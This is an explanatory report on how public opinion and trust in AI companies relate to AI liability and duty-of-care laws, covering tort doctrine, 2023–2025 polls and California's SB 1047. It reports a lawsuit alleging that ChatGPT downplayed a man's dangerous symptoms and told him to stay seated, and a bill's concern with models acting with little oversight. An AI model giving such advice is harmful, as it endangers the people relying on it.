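# Public Opinion, Trust in AI Companies and Political Support for AI Liability and Duty-of-Care Laws

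## What AI liability laws do and how opinion could lead to one

AI liability laws determine who must pay, or otherwise be held legally responsible, when an artificial intelligence system harms someone. Most of the rules that American courts apply to such harm are older than the technology. They belong to tort law, which provides remedies for harm caused by another person's wrongful or injurious conduct, and they come mainly from state judges and legislatures rather than Congress. Since chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT came into general use, legislators in the American states, Congress and the European Union have proposed statutes specific to AI. Some would make it easier for injured people to sue, or would require companies to guard against harm in advance. Others would create a liability shield, which protects companies from some or all lawsuits.

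Over the same years, large majorities have told pollsters that AI companies should be liable for the harm their systems cause. Political scientists have studied whether and how public opinion becomes law for decades, mostly on older subjects such as defence spending and the minimum wage. Their findings give some reason to expect that this support will lead to AI liability laws and some reason to doubt it.

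### One injury under several rules

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. As CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, Winters had asked ChatGPT in 2025 about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that the chatbot treated the symptoms as minor, told him to stay in his recliner, and said real concern would be warranted only after eight to ten more episodes. Weeks later blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, which Legal Newsline described in *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, his doctors concluded that the clots had probably formed because he had moved so little. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and under its terms of service, users accept that they rely on the output at their own risk.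 Winters's claims remain allegations. He pleaded both negligence and strict product liability, and the difference between those claims is a large part of what a legislature would have to settle.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from failing to take reasonable care. Under the elements in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), Winters would ordinarily have to prove that OpenAI owed him a duty and breached it, that he suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. The injury would be easy to prove, but the content of the duty is less clear because it varies with the defendant. A motorist owes other people reasonable care, while a doctor owes patients the profession's prevailing standard of care. Winters's lawyers say ChatGPT behaved like a medical authority, while OpenAI says that it is not a doctor.

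According to AI Frontiers in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, courts decide whether a company breached its duty by weighing the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. Prompting a user to seek urgent care would be a light burden compared with a fatal embolism. Foreseeability depends on what the company could have known at the time. In August 2025 a medical journal published the case of a 60-year-old man who developed bromide poisoning from taking sodium bromide after asking ChatGPT for diet advice, which Live Science covered in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. That report came about three weeks after Winters's embolism, so it could not have warned OpenAI in his case, but it would make a similar injury in 2026 harder to call unforeseeable. To prove causation, Winters must show that he would have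 escaped the injury without the breach, and that the link between the breach and the injury was direct enough for the law to count.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The best-known form is product liability, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products. A common justification is that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the person it injures. Courts developed this law in response to new machines. In the nineteenth century, most people could recover damages only from a seller they had a contract with. According to a history in Lawfare, that limit fell in the early twentieth century with *MacPherson v. Buick*.

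Winters would have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product before he could use these rules. Many courts have confined product liability to tangible things and treated software as a service, or as a vehicle for ideas that the First Amendment protects. Some courts have recently moved away from this view. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal district court held that a character chatbot was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, such as a lack of age verification. The court dismissed the parts of the claim that rested on what the chatbot had expressed. This distinction is a problem for Winters because his injury came from advice, so he would do better to trace it to a design choice. His complaint already does this in part by citing the memory feature that let ChatGPT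 store details of his faith and work them into messages about his health.

Strict product liability has also drifted back towards negligence for claims about a product's design or warnings, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). The plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate, which is close to showing carelessness. Liability without any proof of fault remains for manufacturing defects, where an individual unit is made incorrectly. A legislature could extend that version to AI, but no American jurisdiction has done so, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's strict rule covers AI products released from December 9, 2026. In Britain, an expert group called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks strict product liability probably covers AI only inside physical goods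 such as household appliances, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Negligence law already includes this duty, but Winters could sue only once he was hurt. A statutory duty would bind OpenAI beforehand, and officials could act on a missing safeguard without waiting for a victim. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) argues for such a statute to protect children. Duty-of-care bills are now before Congress, and Nonnecke compares them with the federal safety laws for cars and consumer products. She answers the objection that the duty would crush small firms by arguing that courts judge reasonableness by circumstances, so they would be unlikely to hold a start-up to the same standard as a large company. That flexibility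 also means no company can know in advance exactly what the duty requires.

### Who may enforce the rules

An injured person can sue for negligence or over a defective product, but can sue under a new statute only if the legislature has allowed it, usually by including a private right of action. Illinois included one in its law on fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data, which lets anyone aggrieved by a violation sue.

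Every state also has a statute against deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes cover unfair practices too. The state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, is the main enforcer, although many states also let consumers sue. An attorney general who thought that OpenAI had misled the public about health advice could bring a case without Winters's involvement, and Winters might receive no money from it.

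Regulators are the remaining possibility, and their authority depends on the type of product. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, has described AI products as ranging from those outside its remit to those at the centre of it, and has conceded that users find this confusing. A general chatbot that people ask about chest pain is hard to classify.

The kinds of remedy overlap more than this division suggests, because a lawsuit can seek orders one would expect from a safety regulator. Besides damages, Winters wants the court to order changes that could force OpenAI to withdraw the model he used and to suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors certify them.

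Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Depending on its wording, a federal statute may displace state rules entirely or only in part. In several cases, patients claimed that health insurers had let algorithms do the work of doctors in denying coverage. According to the Congressional Research Service, two district courts held that the Medicare statute preempted the patients' claims under state consumer law but not their claims for breach of contract. In a similar case about private insurance, which involved a different federal statute, the consumer claims survived. A federal AI law could therefore end suits like that of Winters or leave them untouched, regardless of what else it did about safety.

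### What "hold companies liable" leaves open

A respondent can agree that AI companies should be liable without choosing between negligence and strict liability, choosing between private suits and enforcement by officials, or deciding how much a company should pay when other people share the blame.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to act as mock jurors in invented accidents involving generative AI. The jurors divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the company deploying the system, the person using it and the AI system itself. Each juror saw two cases, and 36% put some of the fault on the AI in at least one of them. The researchers then explained that software cannot be a defendant and asked for a new division among the other three. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. By a narrower measure,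 which counts only answers where the company ended up with less than its proportionate part, blame moved away from the company in 26 of 95.

One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the loss was $100,000, the victim would now recover $75,000 instead of $90,000 under comparative negligence, which deducts the victim's own share of the fault. Under contributory negligence, which bars recovery by any victim who is even slightly at fault, the victim would recover nothing in either case. Another rule determines who pays when one wrongdoer has no money, such as a scammer who used the company's voice generator. Under joint and several liability, a company only 1% at fault can owe the victim's entire compensation, while under proportionate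 liability it owes only its 1% share.

These were verdicts in made-up cases, not opinions about legislation, and the sample was small. They also do not show that people want to spare companies. The same researchers cite earlier work by Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected the developers to pay more. Still, people who are angry at a machine do not necessarily want its maker to pay.

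### From a preference to a statute

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien has set out what must happen for policy to follow the public. His essay *On Policy Responsiveness* anchors a debate that Ryan (2026) introduced in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*. Wlezien divides the conditions into demand, which comes from the public, and supply, which comes from officials. He relates the two in an equation:

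$$P = a + BP^* + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is actual policy and $P^*$ is the policy level the typical citizen prefers, on the same scale. $B$ measures how much policy differs between places, or changes over time, for each unit of difference in preference. The constant $a$ is a general tilt in policy unrelated to preferences, and $\varepsilon$ is every other influence.

In a hypothetical example, AI liability laws are scored from 0, no liability for AI companies, to 10, the strictest liability anyone proposes. The typical voter in three states wants 4, 6 and 8, and the laws score 2, 3 and 4, so $B$ is one half and $a$ is zero. Policy is responsive because the laws are stricter where voters want stricter liability, but no state has the law its typical voter wants. Congruence means that law matches opinion, which requires $B$ to equal 1 and $a$ to equal 0, with little left over in $\varepsilon$.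 If the laws scored 2, 4 and 6 instead, they would rise point for point with opinion ($B = 1$), but each would be two points below what the typical voter wants ($a = -2$).

Many scholars, including Wlezien, also use "responsiveness" in a stricter sense, to mean that officials change policy because the public's preferences have changed. Only this sense supports the idea that polls could cause a liability law. Such responsiveness is hard to establish because voters and legislators may both be reacting to the same event, and because polls seldom measure $P^*$. People who support a minimum wage of $12 might prefer $15 or $11, and several different figures can each have majority support. The same could easily be true of liability rules.

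Public demand for an AI liability law begins with people having a preference. Survey answers are weak evidence of a preference when the subject is unfamiliar, especially if the pollster offers no "don't know" option and people guess. The preference must then become salient, meaning that it matters to people compared with other issues, above all when they vote. Wlezien finds that policy follows opinion mainly on highly salient subjects. On less salient ones, parties and interest groups have more freedom to shape policy.

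A politician can lose votes by backing a law that most voters want if its opponents are more likely to vote on the issue. Suppose that in an electorate of 1,000 voters, 80% favour an AI liability law and 20% oppose it. Only 2% of the supporters will let the law decide their vote, but 10% of the opponents will, perhaps because their jobs depend on the industry. A politician who backs the law gains 16 votes from the 800 supporters and loses 20 from the 200 opponents, a net loss of four. If 3% of the supporters voted on the issue, they would bring 24 votes and the politician would gain four overall, although nobody had changed their mind about the law. With opinion split 80 to 20, the politician breaks even when supporters are a quarter as likely as opponents to vote on the issue.

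Politicians must also notice what the public wants. Researchers have found that politicians often misjudge the size of majorities, though they tend to do better on issues that voters care about. Politicians then need a reason to act. For cautious legislators, expecting voters to reward or punish them at the next election may be enough, even if voters never do.

A bill must then compete with other business for a place on the legislature's agenda and survive each veto point, a stage at which one person or body can stop it, such as a committee, the Senate filibuster or a governor's signature. If a bill had an independent 70% chance of surviving each of five veto points, it would become law about 17% of the time. Separated powers may also strengthen the public's influence. Wlezien reports that systems in which the executive and the legislature balance each other appear more responsive, because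 each can correct the other; on American defence budgets, Congress has altered presidents' requests in the direction that opinion favoured.

Demand for more regulation can also fall because government has acted. Wlezien compares the public to a thermostat, since people ask for more policy only while they have less than they want. Demand is $P^* - P$, the policy people want minus the policy they have. If voters want liability at 8 and the law stands at 2, the gap is 6. If the legislature then moves the law to 5, the gap shrinks to 3, and fewer people will tell a pollster that government should do more, even though their preferences haven't changed. A drop in support for new AI rules could therefore mean that people have lost interest or that they have got part of what they asked for. Action by a state may also lower demand for action by Congress.

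It is uncertain how far the thermostatic model applies to AI. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* ties it to partisan issues, on which people expect different policies from different parties and adjust their preferences when control of government changes. Nonpartisan issues lack that trigger, so if AI liability remains nonpartisan, a change of government may not raise or lower public demand for it.

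### The claim and its rival

Public opinion could lead to AI liability laws by changing the political risks for legislators. Where most voters in both parties want companies to be held responsible for harm, a legislator can sponsor a liability bill at little risk, and a publicised injury may draw enough attention to the issue to make opposing the bill risky. If this is right, candidates who favour liability should gain votes for that position, and the share of people who rank AI among their main concerns should grow. Bills should also be more successful where and when concern is higher.

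The rival claim is that such sentiment, however widespread, does not get the laws enacted. On this account, people agree with a general statement in a poll without having a particular rule in mind, then vote on other issues, while the companies that would be liable know exactly which clause they want removed. Support can therefore stay high for years while bills fail, and the laws that do pass will be narrower than what majorities support, perhaps covering only children or leaving out the right to sue.

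A statute that follows a rise in public concern would not settle the dispute by itself. In his reply to Wlezien, *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, Bagg (2026) warns that powerful groups can shape both what people tell pollsters and what legislators enact, so the two can move together without the public having led. He also doubts that survey answers always express people's own wishes in a sense worth honouring. These objections apply to both support for and opposition to AI liability, since companies and their critics both try to persuade the public. They also make the order of events as important as the size of the majority.

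## 2023: the first polls, and whether fear or distrust predicts support for rules

Before ChatGPT, pollsters rarely asked Americans about AI, but many people were already posting about it online. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used those posts to test whether public attention to AI led congressional attention or followed it. He collected about 4.9 million Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mention artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. He used the articles as a rough gauge of the national mood.

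Schiff then searched the texts for keywords for three ways of framing AI, as a source of innovation and economic growth, as an ethical and social problem, and as a contest with China. A message could have more than one frame. Liability belongs mostly to the ethical frame, which includes subjects such as bias, safety and accountability.

Schiff counted the messages by week and compared the counts using ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models, which allow for trends and for the way one week's total carries over into the next. A plain correlation would mislead, because two growing series rise together even when neither affects the other. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on AI that week than their average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. The increase was 20% for the innovation frame, 13% for ethics, and 4% for competition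 with China. The ethics result could easily be chance (p = 0.149).

Those figures compare messages within the same week, so they can't show which group's attention changed first. Schiff tested this with vector autoregression, a model in which each group's attention depends on its own and the other groups' attention in the previous two weeks. Earlier public messages accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI, and Congress had no comparable influence on the public. Again, the public appeared to lead on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition.

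The ethics result is weaker evidence of congressional indifference than it sounds. A p-value of 0.149 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 31%, which includes the 20% that Schiff estimated for innovation. Members of Congress posted only about two messages a week on ethics, so a real effect would have been easy to miss. They were also becoming more interested in ethics for some other reason. Its share of their AI messages rose from almost zero to about half over the three years, while its share of the public's rose from 5% or 6% to 8%.

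Schiff warns against reading the results as cause and effect, since an outside event could have prompted both groups to discuss AI. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not a cross-section of voters, and their messages show attention to AI rather than a preference for any law. The study is evidence about how AI reaches the agenda of Congress, but polls are needed to learn what people want Congress to do about it.

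### The first polls after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months pollsters were asking about AI regularly. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024, includes more than two dozen American polls from 2023. Many of them asked about a federal agency for AI.

One of the more careful early polls came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023. It recruited them through Prolific, an online panel whose members are not typical of the country. To correct for this, the researchers estimated opinion for each combination of age, sex, race, income, education and party, then weighted the estimates by each group's share of the adult population. They asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs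 and medical devices. An estimated 70% of adults would say yes and 21% no.

In January, Monmouth University had asked almost the same question by telephone, and only 55% were in favour. Other pollsters, including Public First and Data for Progress (a group that AI Impacts warns may have an agenda), got results between or below these. In September, Vanderbilt University asked 1,006 adults about an agency without comparing it to any existing one (*VPA AI Polling Report 10.9.23*, 2023).

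| Pollster and month (2023) | Comparison with the FDA? | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | Yes | 55% | 41% | 57% |
| Public First, March | Yes | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March | No | 62% | 27% | 70% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Yes | 70% | 21% | 77% |
| Vanderbilt University, September | No | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| Data for Progress, September | No | 62% | 27% | 70% |

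Every poll found more support than opposition, but the size of the majority varied, and differences in the share of undecided respondents don't fully explain the variation. The figures also don't show a trend. Support was 15 points higher in the Rethink Priorities poll than in the Monmouth poll three months earlier, but the two pollsters reached people in different ways. Of the pollsters in the table, only Data for Progress repeated a question, and its result did not change between March and September.

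Wording mattered at least as much on a proposed pause in AI research. In early April YouGov showed people a message supporting a six-month pause, then found 69% in favour and 13% against. Rethink Priorities mentioned technology leaders on both sides and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

Rethink Priorities also asked people how much they worried about AI in daily life. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. When people had to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI. Forty-eight percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected the reverse. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public would be broadly receptive to regulation but did not worry much about AI, which in Wlezien's terms is a preference with low salience.

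### The 73% who would hold companies liable

In September 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, published a liability poll that campaigners could cite. According to AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, dated September 19, 73% of voters believed AI companies should be liable for harm from the technology they create, and 11% believed they should not. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online from September 2 to 6, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points.

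AIPI had a stake in the results. Daniel Colson founded it to advocate oversight of AI and to prevent catastrophes, and the release describes plans to build relationships with lawmakers through polling and to pressure them to act. It also says that AIPI will both gauge and shape public opinion. The margin of error covers random sampling error but not the choice or wording of questions, through which a sponsor's views would affect the results.

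The release paraphrases the liability question instead of quoting it. The paraphrase leaves out whether respondents first read arguments for and against, as they did for some other questions in the same survey. In an earlier release from that survey, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, AIPI explained that it had simplified a question about publishing powerful models because it thought few respondents would know what a model's "weights" were.

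Still, there is little sign that AIPI found support where a neutral pollster would have found none. In the same survey, 64% backed a government organisation to audit AI, and days later Vanderbilt's poll found 62% support for a federal agency. The questions differ, but the levels of support are close. Opposition was much lower in AIPI's survey (14%, against 38% in Vanderbilt's), probably because everyone in Vanderbilt's published results took a side, so AIPI's lopsided margins are less informative than its majorities. If slanted wording had moved 15 points from opposition to support on liability, the true figures would have been 58% to 26%, still a large majority. In a later British poll by YouGov, 64% favoured making companies legally liable for damage caused by AI.

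Worry about AI can't account for most of this support. In April, about 28% of adults worried about it a fair amount or more. Even if all of them favoured liability, they would make up less than two fifths of the 73% who did. The comparison is rough, since one poll covered adults and the other covered voters five months later, but the gap is wide. Many supporters of liability must have been fairly relaxed about AI. They may have thought that anyone who causes harm should pay for it, or they may have distrusted the companies.

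The motive behind this support matters politically. If people support rules because they fear the technology, support should grow after accidents or startling new capabilities and shrink if AI comes to seem harmless. A scandal could raise support that comes from distrust of companies, even if the technology hasn't changed, and companies could lower that support by behaving well or promising to.

Distrust was common in 2023, but its level depended on the question. In a June Ipsos poll listed by AI Impacts, 15% trusted the companies and groups developing AI to do so responsibly, and 83% did not. In July several companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Ipsos asked whether people trusted them to keep those commitments. 48% did and 42% did not. In AIPI's September survey, 68% thought that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for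 the public.

The July poll also suggests that people can trust AI companies and still want regulation. It found that 48% of respondents trusted the companies to keep their commitments, while 71% wanted Congress to make those commitments legally binding. Because those figures add up to 119%, at least 19% of respondents, or about one American in five, must have both trusted the companies and wanted a law.

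### Perceived risk and trust in the American data

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) tested fear and distrust together as predictors of support for AI rules. It used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023 with quotas to match the census. It measured support for two kinds of policy on scales from 1 to 7. The slowdown scale averaged answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The ban scale averaged answers about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient machines. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for bans, both above the midpoint of 4.

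The measure of perceived risk combined four statements, on whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. The measure of trust in AI companies combined a general question about trust with two more specific questions, on whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. The measure of trust in government combined general trust with beliefs about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. A separate scale measured trust in AI systems such as chatbots and robots.

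People who want AI slowed also tend to want bans, so the researchers estimated the two relationships jointly, using seemingly unrelated regression. They first included the trust measures, along with age, sex, income, politics and other background characteristics, and then added perceived risk. The coefficients are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor are half a standard deviation higher in support, if everything else in the model is equal.

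| Predictor | Slowdown, risk left out | Slowdown, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support. People who score one standard deviation higher on perceived risk support a slowdown more, by about three quarters of a point on the seven-point scale. Those who score one standard deviation higher on trust in AI companies support it less, by about a fifth of a point. Trust in companies has no detectable association with support for bans once the model includes perceived risk.

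This could understate the role of distrust. People who trusted AI companies also saw less risk in AI (a correlation of −0.39), perhaps because they trusted the companies. If so, a model that compares people with equal perceptions of risk leaves out part of trust's effect. On this reading, which Bullock and colleagues suggest for bans, distrust works mainly by making AI seem dangerous. The coefficient of −0.27 would then better measure trust's whole effect on support for a slowdown, and −0.14 would measure only the part that does not pass through perceived risk.

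The coefficients for risk may also be too high because some of the questions are very similar. A person who has just agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction has nearly answered the question about banning AI smarter than humans. The researchers ran a standard test for distortion caused by asking all the questions in one survey and found no sign of a serious problem, though they describe such tests as only suggestive.

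Their result on trust in government is less robust than it looks in the table. In the raw data, people who trusted government more were no more supportive of a slowdown or a ban, and on the single question about general trust they were somewhat less supportive. The positive relationship with support for a slowdown appears only after adjustment, when we compare people who trust AI companies and AI systems equally. People who trust government tend to trust AI companies too, and trust in companies goes with lower support, which hides any opposite effect in the raw data. But when the researchers replaced their three-part measure with the single question about trust, the coefficient for a slowdown fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Part of the original figure therefore reflects a belief that governments are able to regulate AI, rather than trust in them.

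### Seven countries in 2025

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reached a different conclusion about trust. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents' average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a seven-point scale, was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States.

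People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than those who saw it as more of an opportunity, after adjustment for country, background and other attitudes. Those who chose the middle answer, that AI was neither, scored lowest, so support for regulation does not simply rise with fear. Some people who choose middle answers may have no firm view about AI, and some enthusiasts want rules for it.

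The researchers report no significant association between trust in technology companies and support for regulation. People with high trust scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true difference could well be zero. When the researchers instead modelled whether a person agreed at all that AI needs regulation, the odds of agreeing were about 30% higher among people with high trust, a statistically significant difference. The result therefore depends on the model, but neither model supports the idea that distrust of companies produces demand for regulation.

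The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment, a method that has people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had three features:

- its purpose, which was either to protect people from harm by AI or to promote innovation;
- its author, either government authorities or technology firms;
- its level, either national or international.

Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. They picked one from each pair and rated both. Because the proposals' features varied at random, the experiment could show which features caused people to choose a proposal more often. Conjoint experiments also require people to make trade-offs, unlike a question about whether AI needs regulation.

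Proposals for safety won about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Government beat technology firms by 3 points, and international rules beat national ones by the same margin. The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When people had to choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety about 61% of the time. This is a clear preference but not a consensus, and the split is much closer than the 73% to 11% in AIPI's liability poll.

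The gap was 22 points in Britain, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, where it was not statistically significant. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions. When Lundgren and Tallberg repeated the analysis with only those who passed, the preferences were, if anything, slightly stronger.

The study also found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker in an elite group (people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs) than among people with none of these. If legislators mostly talk to people like those in the elite group, they may underestimate how much the wider public cares about safety, although the study did not include legislators.

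### Why the studies disagree about trust

The raw correlations already differ, so the statistical adjustments did not create the disagreement. Trust in companies correlates with support for a slowdown at −0.41 in the American study, and with support for regulation at 0.04 in the seven-country study. Perceived risk correlates positively with support in both studies, but at 0.60 in the first and 0.11 in the second. Either the questions measured different things or the respondents differed.

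The difference in policies is probably the main explanation. A slowdown or a ban would do AI companies great harm, so people who trust those companies have a reason to oppose it. Regulation in general may not harm them at all. In the conjoint experiment, even national rules that technology firms would write to promote innovation scored about 4.5 out of 7, above the midpoint. Someone who trusts technology companies can agree that AI requires regulation of that kind. The Ipsos respondents who trusted companies and still wanted binding commitments are another example.

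Rethink Priorities found something similar within a single survey. People who worried more about AI, or who thought extinction more likely, were more inclined to support a pause in research. They also tended to be more supportive of an agency like the FDA, but that relationship was not robust. The respondents and the measure of worry were the same, so the difference must come from the policy.

The questions also covered different companies. Bullock and colleagues asked about the creators of AI, and about faults that would make regulation seem necessary, such as putting profits before safety. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how much confidence people had in "technology companies", which could bring to mind a favourite phone or a search engine. Answers to such a general question should predict views on AI policy less well, but that would not explain why the association turned slightly positive,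 so the difference in wording is at best part of the answer.

Differences between countries are harder to assess. The seven-country analysis compares people with others in their own country but combines the results into one estimate, and Americans are only about a seventh of the sample. Distrust could predict more support for regulation in the United States and less in India or South Africa, where people had much more confidence in technology companies than in government. The size of the safety gap shows how far countries can differ. American opinion may also have changed in the two and a half years between the surveys. A separate American estimate from the 2025 data would help to settle this, but Lundgren and Tallberg do not report one.

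The seven-country study does show that trust affects whom people want in charge. In an exploratory analysis, respondents who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government authority than those who did not, although they still leaned slightly towards government. Trust may therefore matter less to whether people want rules for AI than to who they think should write the rules and how much the rules should restrict companies.

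Neither study can show that fear or distrust causes support for rules, because each measured attitudes only once. People may want AI slowed because they distrust the companies, or they may come to distrust the companies for resisting a slowdown. A general dislike of new technology could also produce fear, distrust and support for bans. The randomized conjoint experiment shows that a safety purpose makes people more likely to choose a proposal, but not why some people care about safety more than others. To test whether fear or distrust causes support, researchers would have to change how risky people think AI is or how much they trust the companies. For example, they could tell some respondents about a dangerous capability and others about a company's misconduct, then compare their support.

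Neither study asked about liability, which resembles both kinds of policy. Like a ban, it can cost companies a lot of money, so people who trust the companies may resist it. But it leaves companies free to build what they like as long as they pay for any harm they cause, so people can support it without believing that AI is especially dangerous. The evidence on bans suggests that perceived risk should matter more than trust, but the 73% in AIPI's poll suggests that support for liability extends well beyond people who see much risk, so a precise estimate of either effect would be unwarranted.

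### When people distrust the government too

Many Americans distrusted both AI companies and the government, although distrust of companies is often assumed to make people turn to the government for protection. In the June 2023 Ipsos poll, 72% of respondents did not trust the federal government to regulate AI and 83% did not trust the companies, so at least 55% trusted neither.

Even so, 76% of registered voters in an April 2023 Fox News poll, also on the list by AI Impacts, said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, while 59% had little or no confidence in its ability to do so properly. At least 35% of voters therefore considered federal regulation important but doubted the government could do it properly. In Vanderbilt's poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a federal agency.

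Like Bullock and colleagues, Lundgren and Tallberg found a limited role for trust in government. It was not significantly associated with whether people thought AI needed regulation, but people who trusted their government more also more strongly preferred government rules to rules set by technology firms.

Distrust of government could either help or hurt liability laws. People who trust neither the companies nor the agencies might favor a private right of action. But a legislature must first pass the law, and people who expect little from Congress may see no point in voting on the issue or pressing their representatives about it, even if they would count as supporters in a poll.

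## 2024 to early 2025: liability proposals fail in California and Brussels

States can pass liability laws without Congress. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have given developers of the largest AI models a legal duty to guard against catastrophes. Both houses passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Supporters and opponents both polled Californians on the bill that year. Support was 77% in one poll and 28% in another.

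### A duty of care for the largest models

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached Newsom covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

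A developer would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, test it before release, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, its record of following it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer that followed a good protocol could still have lost.

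The bill gave injured people no right to sue. The attorney general could seek a penalty for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that imminently threatened public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted this liability onto users.

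The bill would have done little for someone like Winters, the Florida man suing OpenAI over medical advice. The attorney general could have acted over an injury to one person, but only if it resulted from a breach of the bill's duties, which concerned catastrophes. A death caused by a developer's inability to shut down its model might have qualified, but bad medical advice by itself would not have. The bill left existing rights to sue for negligence in place.

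### Motors, laptops and chatbots

Many opponents objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, compared AI to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. Ng concluded that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. Meta, which publishes its Llama models for anyone to adapt, complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", Government Technology reported.

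Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, answered this argument in a July letter to the Assembly, although it did not yet support the bill. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that. But developers can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This duty would have applied to Anthropic too, which gives its argument some weight, but the company already had a safety policy much like the one the bill required and so had less to change than some competitors.

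The Argument, a magazine, adds that a consumer chatbot results from thousands of product decisions, which a company can make more or less responsibly. Nearly everyone uses these models through a website or app that the developer controls. OpenAI can therefore change ChatGPT's behaviour for every user overnight, whereas a motor manufacturer loses control of a motor once it is sold.

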